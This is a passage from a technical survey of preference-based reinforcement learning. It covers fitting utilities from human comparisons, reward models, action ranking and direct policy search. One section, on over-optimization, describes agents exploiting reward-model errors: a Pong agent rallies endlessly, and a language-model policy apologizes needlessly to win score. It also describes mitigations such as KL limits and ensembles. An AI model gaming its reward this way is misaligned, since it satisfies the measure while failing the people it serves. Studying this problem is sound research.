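Pr(Y ≻ X) = 2e¹⁰ / (2e¹⁰ + e¹⁰) = 2/3

The other two probabilities don't change either, so comparisons can determine utilities only up to a constant. This is harmless when the agent picks one of the three trips, since Z is still the best by the same amount. The constant can matter when the learner gives a number to each step and trajectories differ in length, as with the agent in the previous section that earned the most by never reaching its target. Christiano and colleagues set the average of their fitted rewards to zero. They had also removed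 variable-length episodes for a different reason, which made any remaining constant harmless. For a language model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the judge compares only responses to the same prompt.

The scale of the utilities depends on the value of m assumed for the judge. With m = 1, doubling the utilities to 0, ln 4 and ln 16 would change the predictions to 4/5, 4/5 and 16/17, which don't match the answers. But if the learner assumed m = 1/2, the doubled utilities would fit perfectly.

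The relative spacing between the options comes entirely from the judge's inconsistency. If the judge preferred Z to Y and Y to X every time, any utilities that increased from X to Z would give the right order, and the likelihood would keep rising as the learner moved them further apart. Yet the agent needs the spacing whenever outcomes are uncertain. With utilities of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 for X, Y and Z, an even chance of X or Z is worth exactly as much as Y for certain, which the agent could not work out from the order alone.

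### A single best fit or a range of possibilities

So far the learner has settled on one θ. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior probability for every possible θ and multiplies it by the probability of each answer:

Pr(θ | ζ) ∝ Pr(θ) × p(ζ₁ | θ) × p(ζ₂ | θ) × …

Here p(ζᵢ | θ) is the probability of the judge's i-th answer if θ is correct. Dividing by the total gives the *posterior*, a probability distribution over utility functions.

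Suppose each step lowers the coffee robot's utility by 1, and a spill lowers it by 10, 30 or 50, each with probability 1/3. The average loss from a spill is 30. The short route is better whenever this loss is below 40, so the robot crosses the cable. The judge then prefers a 43-step detour without a spill to a short trip with one. The detour's utility minus the short trip's is −30, −10 or 10, depending on the loss from a spill. With m = 0.1, the corresponding probabilities of the judge's answer are 5%, 27% and 73%. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 4%, 26% and 70%, the average loss from a spill rises to 43, and the robot takes the long route.

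A best fit would give a cost of 50 and send the robot the same way, but it would not show the 30% chance that this route is wrong. With a linear utility, maximizing the average utility over the posterior is the same as maximizing utility at the average θ. The remaining uncertainty therefore doesn't affect the policy unless the algorithm uses it for something else, such as deciding what to try or ask.

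Novoseller and colleagues use it to decide what to try. Their algorithm draws two utility functions at random from the posterior, each with its own model of the environment, and computes the best policy for each. It then runs both policies, and the judge compares the results. If the two functions penalize a spill differently, the robot may try both routes. As the posterior narrows, the two policies become more alike. They proved that the average shortfall from optimal behaviour tends to zero over time, and believe this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a preference probability that rises linearly with d rather than along a logistic curve.

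Wirth tested four ways of choosing which comparison to ask the judge for. Picking the one expected to change the posterior most was the most reliable. Asking the judge to confirm that the apparently best trajectory was best sometimes left the learner stuck with a poor policy. On two of his four tasks, however, the choice of question made little difference.

### Value, return and reward

A fitted utility can represent a state's long-term value, a whole trajectory's return or a single step's reward. The choice affects how to improve the policy and what happens when the environment changes.

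If U(s) is the long-term value of state s, the learner usually fits it to comparisons between states. As with the chess positions, the agent then needs no further reinforcement learning and just chooses the action whose next state has the highest expected value. Wirth and colleagues note that such utilities are difficult to transfer because they depend on a particular optimal policy. If the robot has learned that the spot in front of the cable is bad, it will keep avoiding that spot after someone removes the cable.

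A utility for a whole trajectory's return avoids credit assignment. But it gives no score until the trajectory is complete, so standard methods that learn from rewards at each step cannot use it. The agent instead has to search for policies whose complete trajectories score well. Such a utility may still apply if the environment changes, provided that its features mean the same thing in the new environment.

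Standard reinforcement learning is possible when U(s, a) is the reward for a single step and the trajectory's utility is the sum of these rewards. Rewards are also the easiest to transfer. With the cable gone, the reward is still −1 for a step and −k for a spill, so the robot only has to learn a new policy. Rewards often have a simpler structure than values because they don't depend on how the environment works.

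The fitted function transfers to a new environment only if its outputs are rewards. Knox and colleagues argued that people judge segments by regret, in which case the learner fits something closer to an optimal advantage function. Like a value function, an advantage function depends on the environment, so it would not transfer either.

### Three systems

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, fitted a utility U for whole trajectories. They wanted to train swarms of small robots, for which accurate simulators are hard to build. Each robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, and its policy was a neural network with 121 weights. The robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a ranking SVM fitted U to the rankings. For features, the algorithm clustered similar sensor and motor readings and recorded the share of time a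 robot spent in each cluster, so nobody had to specify what a wall or another robot looked like.

Between demonstrations, the robot practised without the expert. In one task, it had to cross a maze where many places looked identical to its sensors. It tried 70 variants of its policy at a time, scored each with U plus a bonus for behaving differently from earlier policies, and demonstrated the best one. It reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert judged every variant. In another task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the method was about ten times as fast as relying on the expert alone.

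These gains depended on describing policies by their behaviour. When the learner used the network's weights as features, it did no better than asking the expert every time. The tests ran in a simulator, with a fixed rule in place of a human expert. On a simple 4 × 4 grid, a method that only looked for new behaviour did better, finding an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations instead of 30.

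*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) fitted a reward for each state. "Model-free" means that the agent doesn't need to know or estimate how its actions change the state. In each round the agent produced ten trajectories, and the judge usually made one comparison, between the best trajectory so far and a new one with a high score under U. Because U is unreliable in early rounds, they limited how much the policy could change in each round. They measured the change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

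On acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself up, their method reached a median return of −211.3 after 15 rounds. An earlier algorithm that learned preferences between actions reached −385.2. This is a large improvement, but Wirth later suggested that part of a similar gain came from a more flexible way of representing the policy.

They also compared a single best fit with a posterior. Finding the best fit took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling from the posterior took between 80 and 150 seconds. Averaging over the posterior brought no consistent benefit. It worked slightly better for balancing a bicycle and worse for swinging up a pendulum. However, the simulated judge never made a mistake, which removed one of the main reasons for using a posterior. When Wirth later added errors to the judge's answers in the pendulum task, the Bayesian learner still succeeded but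 needed more comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with neural networks and the simulated judge with people. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and typically answered in three to five seconds. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, predicted the reward for each step, and the agent maximized the average of their predictions. The researchers collected comparisons, fitted rewards and trained the policy at the same time.

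In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with a reward fitted to 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, they performed slightly better, possibly because the fitted reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent did better than the standard method in the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never completed the first level of Qbert. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences between games are unreliable.

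The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which there was no obvious reward formula, using 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

The algorithm selected for comparison the clips on which the three networks disagreed most, as a rough substitute for measuring uncertainty with a posterior. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

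### Scoring trajectories the judge has never seen

The main advantage of a fitted utility is that the agent can score new behaviour without asking the judge. Akrour and colleagues' robot could reject dozens of policies between demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to drive alongside other cars using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly 3,000 frames per comparison. They estimate that a separate reward model reduces the amount of interaction a person has to judge by a factor of roughly 1,000. With that reduction, the human labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

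### When the optimizer exploits errors

The same ability creates the main risk. The agent searches through far more behaviour than the judge has seen, and it selects whatever U scores highly, including behaviour that U overrates.

Suppose true utility and the error in U are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent chooses the best of 10 options according to U, its choice has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true utility of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. More search still helps here, but half of the gain in score is error, so the gap between score and true utility keeps growing.

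Results can be worse when the errors are concentrated in behaviour the judge has never seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model example in which the reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can exploit this by apologizing even when it has done nothing wrong.

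Researchers call this problem *over-optimization*. In language models, they usually measure the strength of optimization by the KL divergence K between the trained policy and the *reference policy* it started from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true reward first grows roughly as √K, then levels off or falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. They did not find a clear rule for how this depends on the amount of preference data.

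Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they knew the true reward of every response. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts. They then tested the smaller models on 128 new prompts using *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization, so they tried values up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward that each reward model could achieve.

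This peak grew approximately as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted that model's peaks slightly better when the answers were noisy. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

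The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner has no information about the quality of any others. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n). A policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows. Aouad and colleagues combined these limits:

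gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the probability that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. The formula suggests that K should grow with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks selecting for the reward model's errors. The limit applies to any learner with the same comparisons, including one that never fits a utility function.

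They did not test the rule with human judges or by training a policy with reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The full loop does not meet this condition because it compares examples of its latest policy's behaviour, which may let it learn more from each comparison.

Errors in U do not always lead to a rise and then a fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks every response correctly, so picking its top-rated response from a larger sample cannot make the result systematically worse. Comparisons cannot identify this constant, as in the three-trip example. Errors do harm when they favour some responses over others, especially responses that become common only under strong optimization.

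Several measures reduce the risk. Collecting new comparisons during training can correct U where the policy has begun to exploit it, as in Pong. A limit on K keeps the policy close to behaviour that the judge has seen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) suggests training several reward models and using their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. The learner can then lower the scores of responses on which the models disagree. Theory also supports this kind of caution. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the most likely reward function can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

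## Learning to predict which action is preferred

A learner can also predict the comparisons without giving any option a utility. In the algorithms of this kind that Wirth and colleagues cover, the options are the actions available in one state. The preference model, C(a ≻ a′ | s), predicts whether the judge prefers action a to action a′ in state s.

### One classifier for each pair of actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues treat choosing an action as *label ranking*, the task of putting a fixed set of labels in order for a given object. Here the object is a state and the labels are the actions. Their method trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions. Each classifier takes the state as input and outputs its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the first action is better. Its confidence that the second is better is 1 minus that number.

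To choose an action, the agent runs the classifiers on the current state and adds up their votes. Suppose the coffee robot has a third option at the counter, which is to wait until someone moves the cable. It then needs three classifiers, which might give these outputs:

| Pair | Confidence in the first | Confidence in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Short route or long route | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Short route or waiting | 0.60 | 0.40 |
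| Long route or waiting | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If each classifier casts one whole vote for the action it favours, the short route gets two votes, the long route one and waiting none, so the robot crosses the cable. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead use weighted votes, adding up the classifiers' confidences in each action. The short route then scores 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, the long route 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, and waiting 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the robot goes round. Waiting loses under both counts, but without it the short route would win the weighted vote by 0.55 to 0.45.

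With k actions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the learner needs 3 classifiers for 3 actions, 36 for 9 and 136 for 17. Training time need not grow this fast, because each comparison is an example for only one classifier. If the judge compares five pairs of actions in a state, the learner has five examples to process, whether there are 10 actions or 100. Total training time is proportional to the number of comparisons, and it grows with the square of k only if the judge compares every pair in every state.

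However, a comparison between the short route and waiting gives the learner no information about the long route. A learner fitting a utility function might use the same comparison to adjust the penalty for a step, which affects all three options. With many actions and few comparisons, some classifiers will have hardly any data.

The agent can find the top-ranked of k actions by running only about k log k of the classifiers, so prediction can take less computation than their number suggests. The main obstacle is memory, since a problem with 1,000 actions requires storing 499,500 classifiers. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that pairwise methods have handled up to 1,000 labels in other kinds of classification.

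### From simulated trajectories to a policy

The classifiers need comparisons between actions, and judges find it easier to compare trajectories. Fürnkranz and colleagues bridge this gap with the roll-outs described earlier, in which a simulator tries an action and then follows a given policy. Their algorithm, *preference-based approximate policy iteration*, works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy π and draw a sample of states.
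2. In each sampled state, simulate every action several times, following π after the first step until the task ends or a time limit is reached.
3. For each pair of actions, compare the resulting trajectories. If one action is clearly better, add that comparison to the training set.
4. Train the pairwise classifiers on this set. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state.
5. Discard the training set and repeat from step 2 with the new policy, until the policy stops improving or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

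The algorithm discards old comparisons because they depend on the policy used in the roll-outs, which has since changed. The classifiers also let the policy act in states outside the sample by generalizing from states with similar descriptions.

Step 3 needs a rule for deciding when one action is "clearly better". If trajectories have numerical returns, the algorithm can average them for each action and test whether the averages differ. Without numerical returns, it can pair each trajectory from one action with a trajectory from the other, count how often each action's trajectory is better, and apply a *sign test*, which calculates how likely a count at least that lopsided would be if neither action were better.

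The sign test ignores how bad the losses are, just as ranking policies by their probability of winning does. If the coffee robot's short route won nine pairs out of ten and lost the tenth because of a spill, it would pass the test, because with two equally good actions, one or the other would win at least nine of the ten pairs only about 2% of the time.

### The case for a ranking

Fürnkranz and colleagues present learning to rank actions as a compromise between two established approaches. The first estimates the expected return of every action, which they consider unnecessarily complex because an agent can act optimally without knowing how much better its best action is than the others. The second learns only the best action in each state, which is enough to act on but gives the agent no guidance on what else to try. A ranking identifies both the best action and the most promising alternatives,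 which the agent can use when it explores.

They also argue that rankings are easier to learn from limited simulation. They built on a 2003 algorithm by Lagoudakis and Parr that trains a classifier to predict the best action in a state. It creates a training example only when one action is significantly better than all the rest, and otherwise discards everything it has learned about that state. Suppose actions 1 and 2 are too close to separate, but action 1 clearly beats action 3 and action 2 clearly beats action 4. A ranker can train on those two comparisons, even though the 2003 algorithm would discard the state.

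A ranking doesn't show how much better one action is than another. The second-best action may be almost as good as the best, or it may be disastrous, and an agent exploring by rank cannot tell which. Fürnkranz and colleagues believed this loss of information was minor, but said it still needed proper evaluation.

### Pendulum and mountain car

They tested the argument about training data on two standard control problems. In the first, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pendulum on it, and succeeds if the pendulum stays up for more than 1,000 steps. In the second, the agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. Both tasks normally have three actions, such as full force left, full force right and no force. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, and added random noise to every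 action.

They compared three learners:

- the classifier, which learned only from states with a clear winner;
- a ranker that learned from the same states, using only the comparisons between the winner and each other action;
- a ranker that learned from every clear comparison.

Each learner ran 750 times on each version of each task, with different numbers of states and roll-outs. The table gives the average share of sampled states that produced any training data and the share of all possible pairs that produced a comparison. The two learners that need a clear winner have essentially the same figures.

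| Task | Actions | States used, clear winner needed | States used, all clear comparisons | Pairs used, clear winner needed | Pairs used, all clear comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 58.9% | 73.6% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40.0% | 75.9% | 16.0% | 58.1% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27.3% | 77.6% | 6.1% | 54.3% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 31.6% | 45.3% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23.1% | 51.0% | 9.3% | 31.1% |
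| Mountain car | 9 | 14.9% | 53.9% | 3.3% | 28.1% |

With nine pendulum actions, neighbouring forces have nearly the same effect, so one action is seldom clearly the best. A strong push in the right direction is still easy to tell from a strong push in the wrong one. Each state has 36 pairs of actions. The third learner could use about 20 of them on average and the other two about 2, although all three required the same amount of simulation.

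The extra data improved the policies. As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate fell for the two learners that needed a clear winner, but stayed roughly constant for the third, which used every clear comparison. The third learner also usually needed less simulation to reach a given success rate. Its advantage came from comparisons among the lower-ranked actions rather than from the ranking method, since the second learner used the same method and still got worse with more actions.

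In these experiments, the program computed each comparison from the average numerical rewards of simulated trajectories, with no human judgments involved. The results therefore show that learning from comparisons makes good use of simulations, but not that it works well with human judgments. The researchers also did not test their ranker against a method that learns the expected returns themselves, although they had the rewards needed to do so.

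The experiments used far more roll-outs than a person could judge. Even the smallest setting, with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 roll-outs per action, required 300 roll-outs per round, and the largest three-action setting allowed up to 120,000.

In a further test with five pendulum actions, the researchers compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For a given number of comparisons, the learner did about as well as when every pair was compared, but collecting those comparisons took more simulation. Ten sets of roll-outs can yield 20 comparisons if all five actions are simulated in two states, but at most 5 if one pair is simulated in each of five states. If a person were judging each pair, the number of comparisons would matter more than the number of roll-outs, and comparing only some of the pairs would be little disadvantage.

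### Cancer treatment with incomparable outcomes

The second study used the chemotherapy simulation, in which the learner received no numerical reward. Each month the learner chose a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, with 1.0 being the maximum acceptable dose. The comparisons followed the rule described earlier, which puts survival first and then requires the better course to be at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size.

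The simulation's equations show why many outcomes are incomparable. If a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, one month at a dose of 0.4 results in a tumour size of about 1.70 and a toxicity of 0.53. A dose of 0.7 results in a tumour size of about 1.34 and a toxicity of about 0.89. The higher dose leaves a smaller tumour but greater toxicity, so neither result is better under the rule.

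The risk of death in the first month doesn't show which dose is better either, because it is about 14% for both. In this simulation the risk depends on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. A higher dose adds exactly as much to toxicity as it takes from the tumour, so the sum is 2.225 after either dose. The risks differ only in later months, as toxicity and tumour size affect each other's growth. If the risk stayed at 14% a month, fewer than half of such patients would survive all six months, so chance deaths decide many of the comparisons.

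To reduce the effect of chance, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of treatments for each pair of doses in a state. It recorded a preference as a training example only if one dose won significantly more often by a sign test. An incomparable pair of treatments counted for neither dose.

The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. They compared it with four policies that always gave the same dose and one that chose doses at random. On average, no policy beat another on both toxicity and tumour size. The constant doses of 0.1 and 0.4, for instance, caused less toxicity than the learned policy but left larger tumours.

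A stricter test compares the learned policy with mixtures of the constant policies, in which a doctor randomly assigns each patient one of the constant doses. Such mixtures can achieve average results anywhere between those of the constant policies. None could match the learned policy on both criteria, though one could outperform the random policy. The learned policy also ranked best on the probability of survival, by a statistically significant margin.

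This is reasonable evidence that a learner can do without the penalty of −60 for a death, but Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their policy only with weak alternatives. They did not compare it with one trained on Zhao and colleagues' numerical rewards, so the study does not show which approach leads to better treatment.

The method also handles incomparability only in its training data. Once trained, the classifiers rank all four doses for every patient, including doses whose results the rule treats as incomparable. The policy therefore still trades off toxicity against tumour size, in a way that nobody chose. The trade-off depends on which training comparisons were clear and on how the classifiers generalize from them.

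The rule that survival comes first also doesn't fully carry over from treatments to doses. Suppose one dose kills one patient in ten and gives the other nine slightly better results than a dose that kills nobody. The more lethal dose would win about nine comparisons in ten and pass the sign test. The learned policy's low death rate suggests that this did not cause serious harm in the simulation, but the method doesn't rule out such harm.

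### Several action preferences from one comparison

When this algorithm compares two trajectories, it learns only about their first actions. If a person judged the trajectories, this would waste most of that person's effort. In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013) and *EPMC* (2013), Wirth and Fürnkranz extract further action preferences from states that both trajectories visit. If the trajectories take different actions in such a state, the preference between the whole trajectories is some evidence about which action is better.

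The first paper estimates how strong that evidence is. As Wirth explains in his thesis, the method assumes that the cause of the judge's preference lies in one or more of the shared states, and that the agent behaves optimally everywhere else. It also assumes that a trajectory's chance of winning equals the share of these states in which it took the better action. Before the judge answers, each action is equally likely to be the better one. If there are n shared states, the probability that the winning trajectory took the better action in any particular one of them is then

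(n + 1) / (2n).

This probability is 100% with one shared state, 75% with two, 60% with five and 52.5% with twenty, barely better than a coin flip. A long trajectory therefore yields many action preferences, but each is weak.

This can go wrong for the coffee robot. A long trip and a short trip with a spill share only one state where the robot chose between actions, the counter. If the judge prefers the long trip, the formula attributes the preference to the choice of route with certainty, even though the spill was bad luck. The learner moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new answer, so later trips without a spill can correct the error.

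The method in *EPMC* instead assumes that every step of a trajectory contributes about equally to its total. Suppose the goal is to finish quickly, so each step adds a penalty, and the judge prefers a 60-step trip to a 100-step trip. Both pass through the same state, after which the first trip takes 15 more steps and the second takes 50. The judge has not said how much better the first trip was, so the method starts by treating the two total penalties as about equal. The first trip then received about a quarter of its penalty after the shared state and the second about half, which suggests that the first trip took the better action there.

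If the preferred trip instead had 40 steps left at that state and the other had 30, the same calculation would favour the action from the other trip. Wirth and Fürnkranz treat such a result as a probable estimation error and discard it, even though the other trip did finish sooner from that point.

Both methods needed far fewer comparisons than the 2012 algorithm, which uses at least 300 per round with three actions. On pole balancing and mountain car, the newer methods had learned good policies by the time the older one would have finished one round. The equal-steps version learned from one comparison per round on these two tasks and on acrobot, the two-part pendulum. The probability-based version needed 15 per round for pole balancing and 45 for acrobot. According to the paper on *EPMC*, its method learned somewhat more slowly than a standard algorithm given the numerical rewards, but its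 final policies were almost as good or better.

These tasks fit the equal-steps assumption exactly, since each gives the same reward or penalty for every step. The comparisons also came from the true returns, so they contained no human error.

### Limits and the missing Bellman equation

The 2012 algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state and try every action there. This is easy with a simulated pendulum, but a hospital cannot return a patient to last month's condition to try another dose. The 2013 methods do not need to start from arbitrary states, but they store a separate value for each combination of a state and two actions, so they suit only problems with few distinct states.

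All of these methods need a finite list of actions. A robot arm that can set each joint to any angle has infinitely many, and even a coarse list grows quickly with the number of joints. Ten settings for each of three joints make 1,000 actions and almost half a million pairs.

Roll-outs are necessary because these methods lack a counterpart of the *Bellman equation*, according to which the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In the notation of *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards*, slightly simplified, it is

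v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s, a, s′) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and p is the probability of reaching each one. With this equation, an agent that discovers something about one state can immediately update its estimates for the states that lead there. It doesn't have to run every trajectory to the end.

Rankings of actions do not pass information back in this way. Suppose the coffee robot knows the best action in front of the cable and the best action in the corridor. Neither ranking shows which place is better to be in, so the robot at the counter still cannot choose between them. If an action can lead to several states, the robot also has to weigh them by their probabilities, which normally requires numerical values for the states. Fürnkranz and colleagues called a preference-based equivalent of the Bellman equation the key missing link for a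 similar version of *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates after every step. They also left open when preferences between actions in individual states are enough to reconstruct the best overall policy.

A later paper, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), gives part of the answer. It generalizes the Bellman equations to a larger class of order relations, so equations of this kind don't require numerical rewards. It also shows that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the preferences. The result describes optimal policies, but a preference-based Q-learning would also need a rule for improving its estimates from a limited number of comparisons.

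*Fusing Rewards and Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing a loss on preferences gives the same solution as soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. This links learning from comparisons to existing theory, but the solution is still defined by a numerical reward.

Wirth and Fürnkranz themselves avoided the problem more directly. The 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues, described in the previous section, fits a reward for each state, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies.

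## Searching the space of policies directly

The methods described so far fit a utility function or a set of classifiers and then derive a policy from it. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists two approaches that learn a policy directly. In both, a list of numbers θ, the policy's *parameters*, determines how the agent acts. The coffee robot's policy has one parameter, the probability p of taking the long route, while a policy for balancing a bicycle may have a hundred. The first approach assigns a probability to every possible θ and revises these probabilities after each answer from the judge. The second runs several policies, compares them, and generates new candidates from the winners.

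### A probability for every policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind and can recognize behaviour close to it, even if the judge can't demonstrate it. The learner shows two short trajectories from the same starting state, and the judge picks the one that looks more like the target.

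The learner updates its beliefs as the Bayesian learner of utilities does, except that θ stands for a policy. Its prior on each parameter is normal, with mean 0 and variance 2, so policies with extreme parameters start out improbable.

To calculate the probability of an answer, the learner needs a distance between trajectories. At each time step, Wilson and colleagues take the distance between the two states plus the distance between the two actions, and they add these up over all the steps. Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between τ and the trajectories that policy θ produces from the same starting state. If θ is the target, the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

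Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ( (d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the judge's errors. This is the Gaussian likelihood from the section on utilities, with closeness to the target in place of utility.

Suppose the distance between a long trip and any short trip is 4, and the distance between a short trip with a spill and one without is 1. The judge prefers trajectory A, the long trip, to trajectory B, the short trip with a spill. A robot that takes the long route with probability p is at an average distance of 4(1 − p) from A and 4p + 0.9(1 − p) from B. With σ = 1, the formula gives the judge's answer a probability of 0.1% if the target policy has p = 0, 67% if it has p = 0.5, and almost 100% if it has p = 1. If these three policies were equally likely at first, their probabilities are now about 0.1%, 40% and 60%, so one answer has nearly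 ruled out the policy of always crossing the cable.

The posterior has no simple formula when there are many parameters, so Wilson and colleagues sample from it with *hybrid Monte Carlo*. This algorithm moves randomly through the parameter space but uses the slope of the posterior to find regions of high probability. Estimating d at each step requires running the policy in a simulator that can start from any state. Finally, the learner keeps the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability.

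### What the distance function assumes

The formula contains no reward, so the distance function determines which differences between trajectories matter to the learner. Suppose the target trip follows a straight line without a spill. On one trip the robot follows this line exactly but spills the coffee at the last step. On another it spills nothing but runs 0.1 metres to one side of the line for seven steps. The recorded state is the robot's position and a number that is 1 after a spill and 0 otherwise.

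If we count only the states, the first trip is a distance of 1 from the target and the second is 0.7. The formula therefore gives the trip without a spill a 62% chance of being preferred. If the designer records positions in centimetres, the second distance becomes 70, and the formula predicts that the judge will almost certainly prefer the trip with the spill. The judge's choice of the trip without a spill would then count as strong evidence against the correct policy.

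Matching trajectories step by step also penalizes delays. A robot that waits for one step and then drives the target route perfectly is in the wrong place at every later step until it arrives.

Wirth and colleagues note that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and that Euclidean distance works poorly when states have many dimensions. When states are not continuous, there may be no obvious distance. For example, if two chess positions differ only in the placement of one pawn, one can be a win and the other a loss.

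Assuming a target policy is also restrictive. If the robot finds a safe shortcut the judge had not thought of, a judge who answers as the formula assumes will reject it because it differs from the target.

### Choosing which trajectories to show

Wilson and colleagues tested two rules for choosing questions. Under *query by disagreement*, the learner picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior and simulates both. If their trajectories differ by more than about 1.64σ on average, it shows the judge one trajectory from each policy. Otherwise it tries another state. This avoids pairs that look nearly the same, which are hard to judge.

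Under *expected belief change*, the learner generates a set of candidate pairs, calculates how much each possible answer would change the posterior, and asks about the pair with the largest expected change. In the coffee example, the judge's answer changed the three probabilities by a total of 0.67, and the opposite answer would have changed them by 0.84. Before asking, the learner gave the judge's answer a probability of 56%, so the expected change was 0.74.

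They compared these rules with choosing questions at random on four simulated tasks. Acrobot and pole balancing each had 12 policy parameters, mountain car had 16, and bicycle balancing had 100. The judge saw only short excerpts, such as 10 steps of mountain car or 300 steps (a few seconds) of a bicycle ride that should last 30,000 steps.

The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random questions, but in mountain car it needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Policies drawn at random from the prior often behaved almost identically there, so the judge's answers contained little information. In acrobot, 25 random questions were enough, which left little room for improvement. The choice of questions also made little difference for the bicycle. Expected belief change was slightly better than query by disagreement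 in every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

In these tests, a program compared trajectories using a well-designed target policy and the same distance function as the learner. The results therefore show that the inference works when the distance function is right, but not how badly it fails when a person judges by something else.

### Racing policies against each other

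Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) present a method that avoids the distance function in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (2014) develops the method further. They build on the *evolution strategy*, an algorithm that samples a batch of candidates, ranks them, and samples the next batch closer to the best ones. The algorithm uses only the ranking, so comparisons can replace numerical scores if they are enough to rank a batch of policies.

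The ranking depends on win rates. One policy beats another if its trajectory is the better of the two more than half the time, with incomparable pairs counting as half a win for each. Because this relation can contain cycles, the algorithm ranks each policy by how many of the others it beats. With the settings of the 2014 article, it works as follows:

1. Sample seven policies from the current search distribution.
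2. Run each policy once more and compare its trajectories with those of its rivals.
3. For each pair of policies, calculate the win rate so far and a confidence interval around it.
4. If the whole interval lies above or below one half, treat that pair as settled.
5. Select any policy that the settled pairs guarantee a place in the top three, and discard any that they rule out. Repeat from step 2 for the pairs that still matter.
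6. When every policy has been selected or discarded, or the number of runs reaches a limit, move the search distribution towards the top three and return to step 1.

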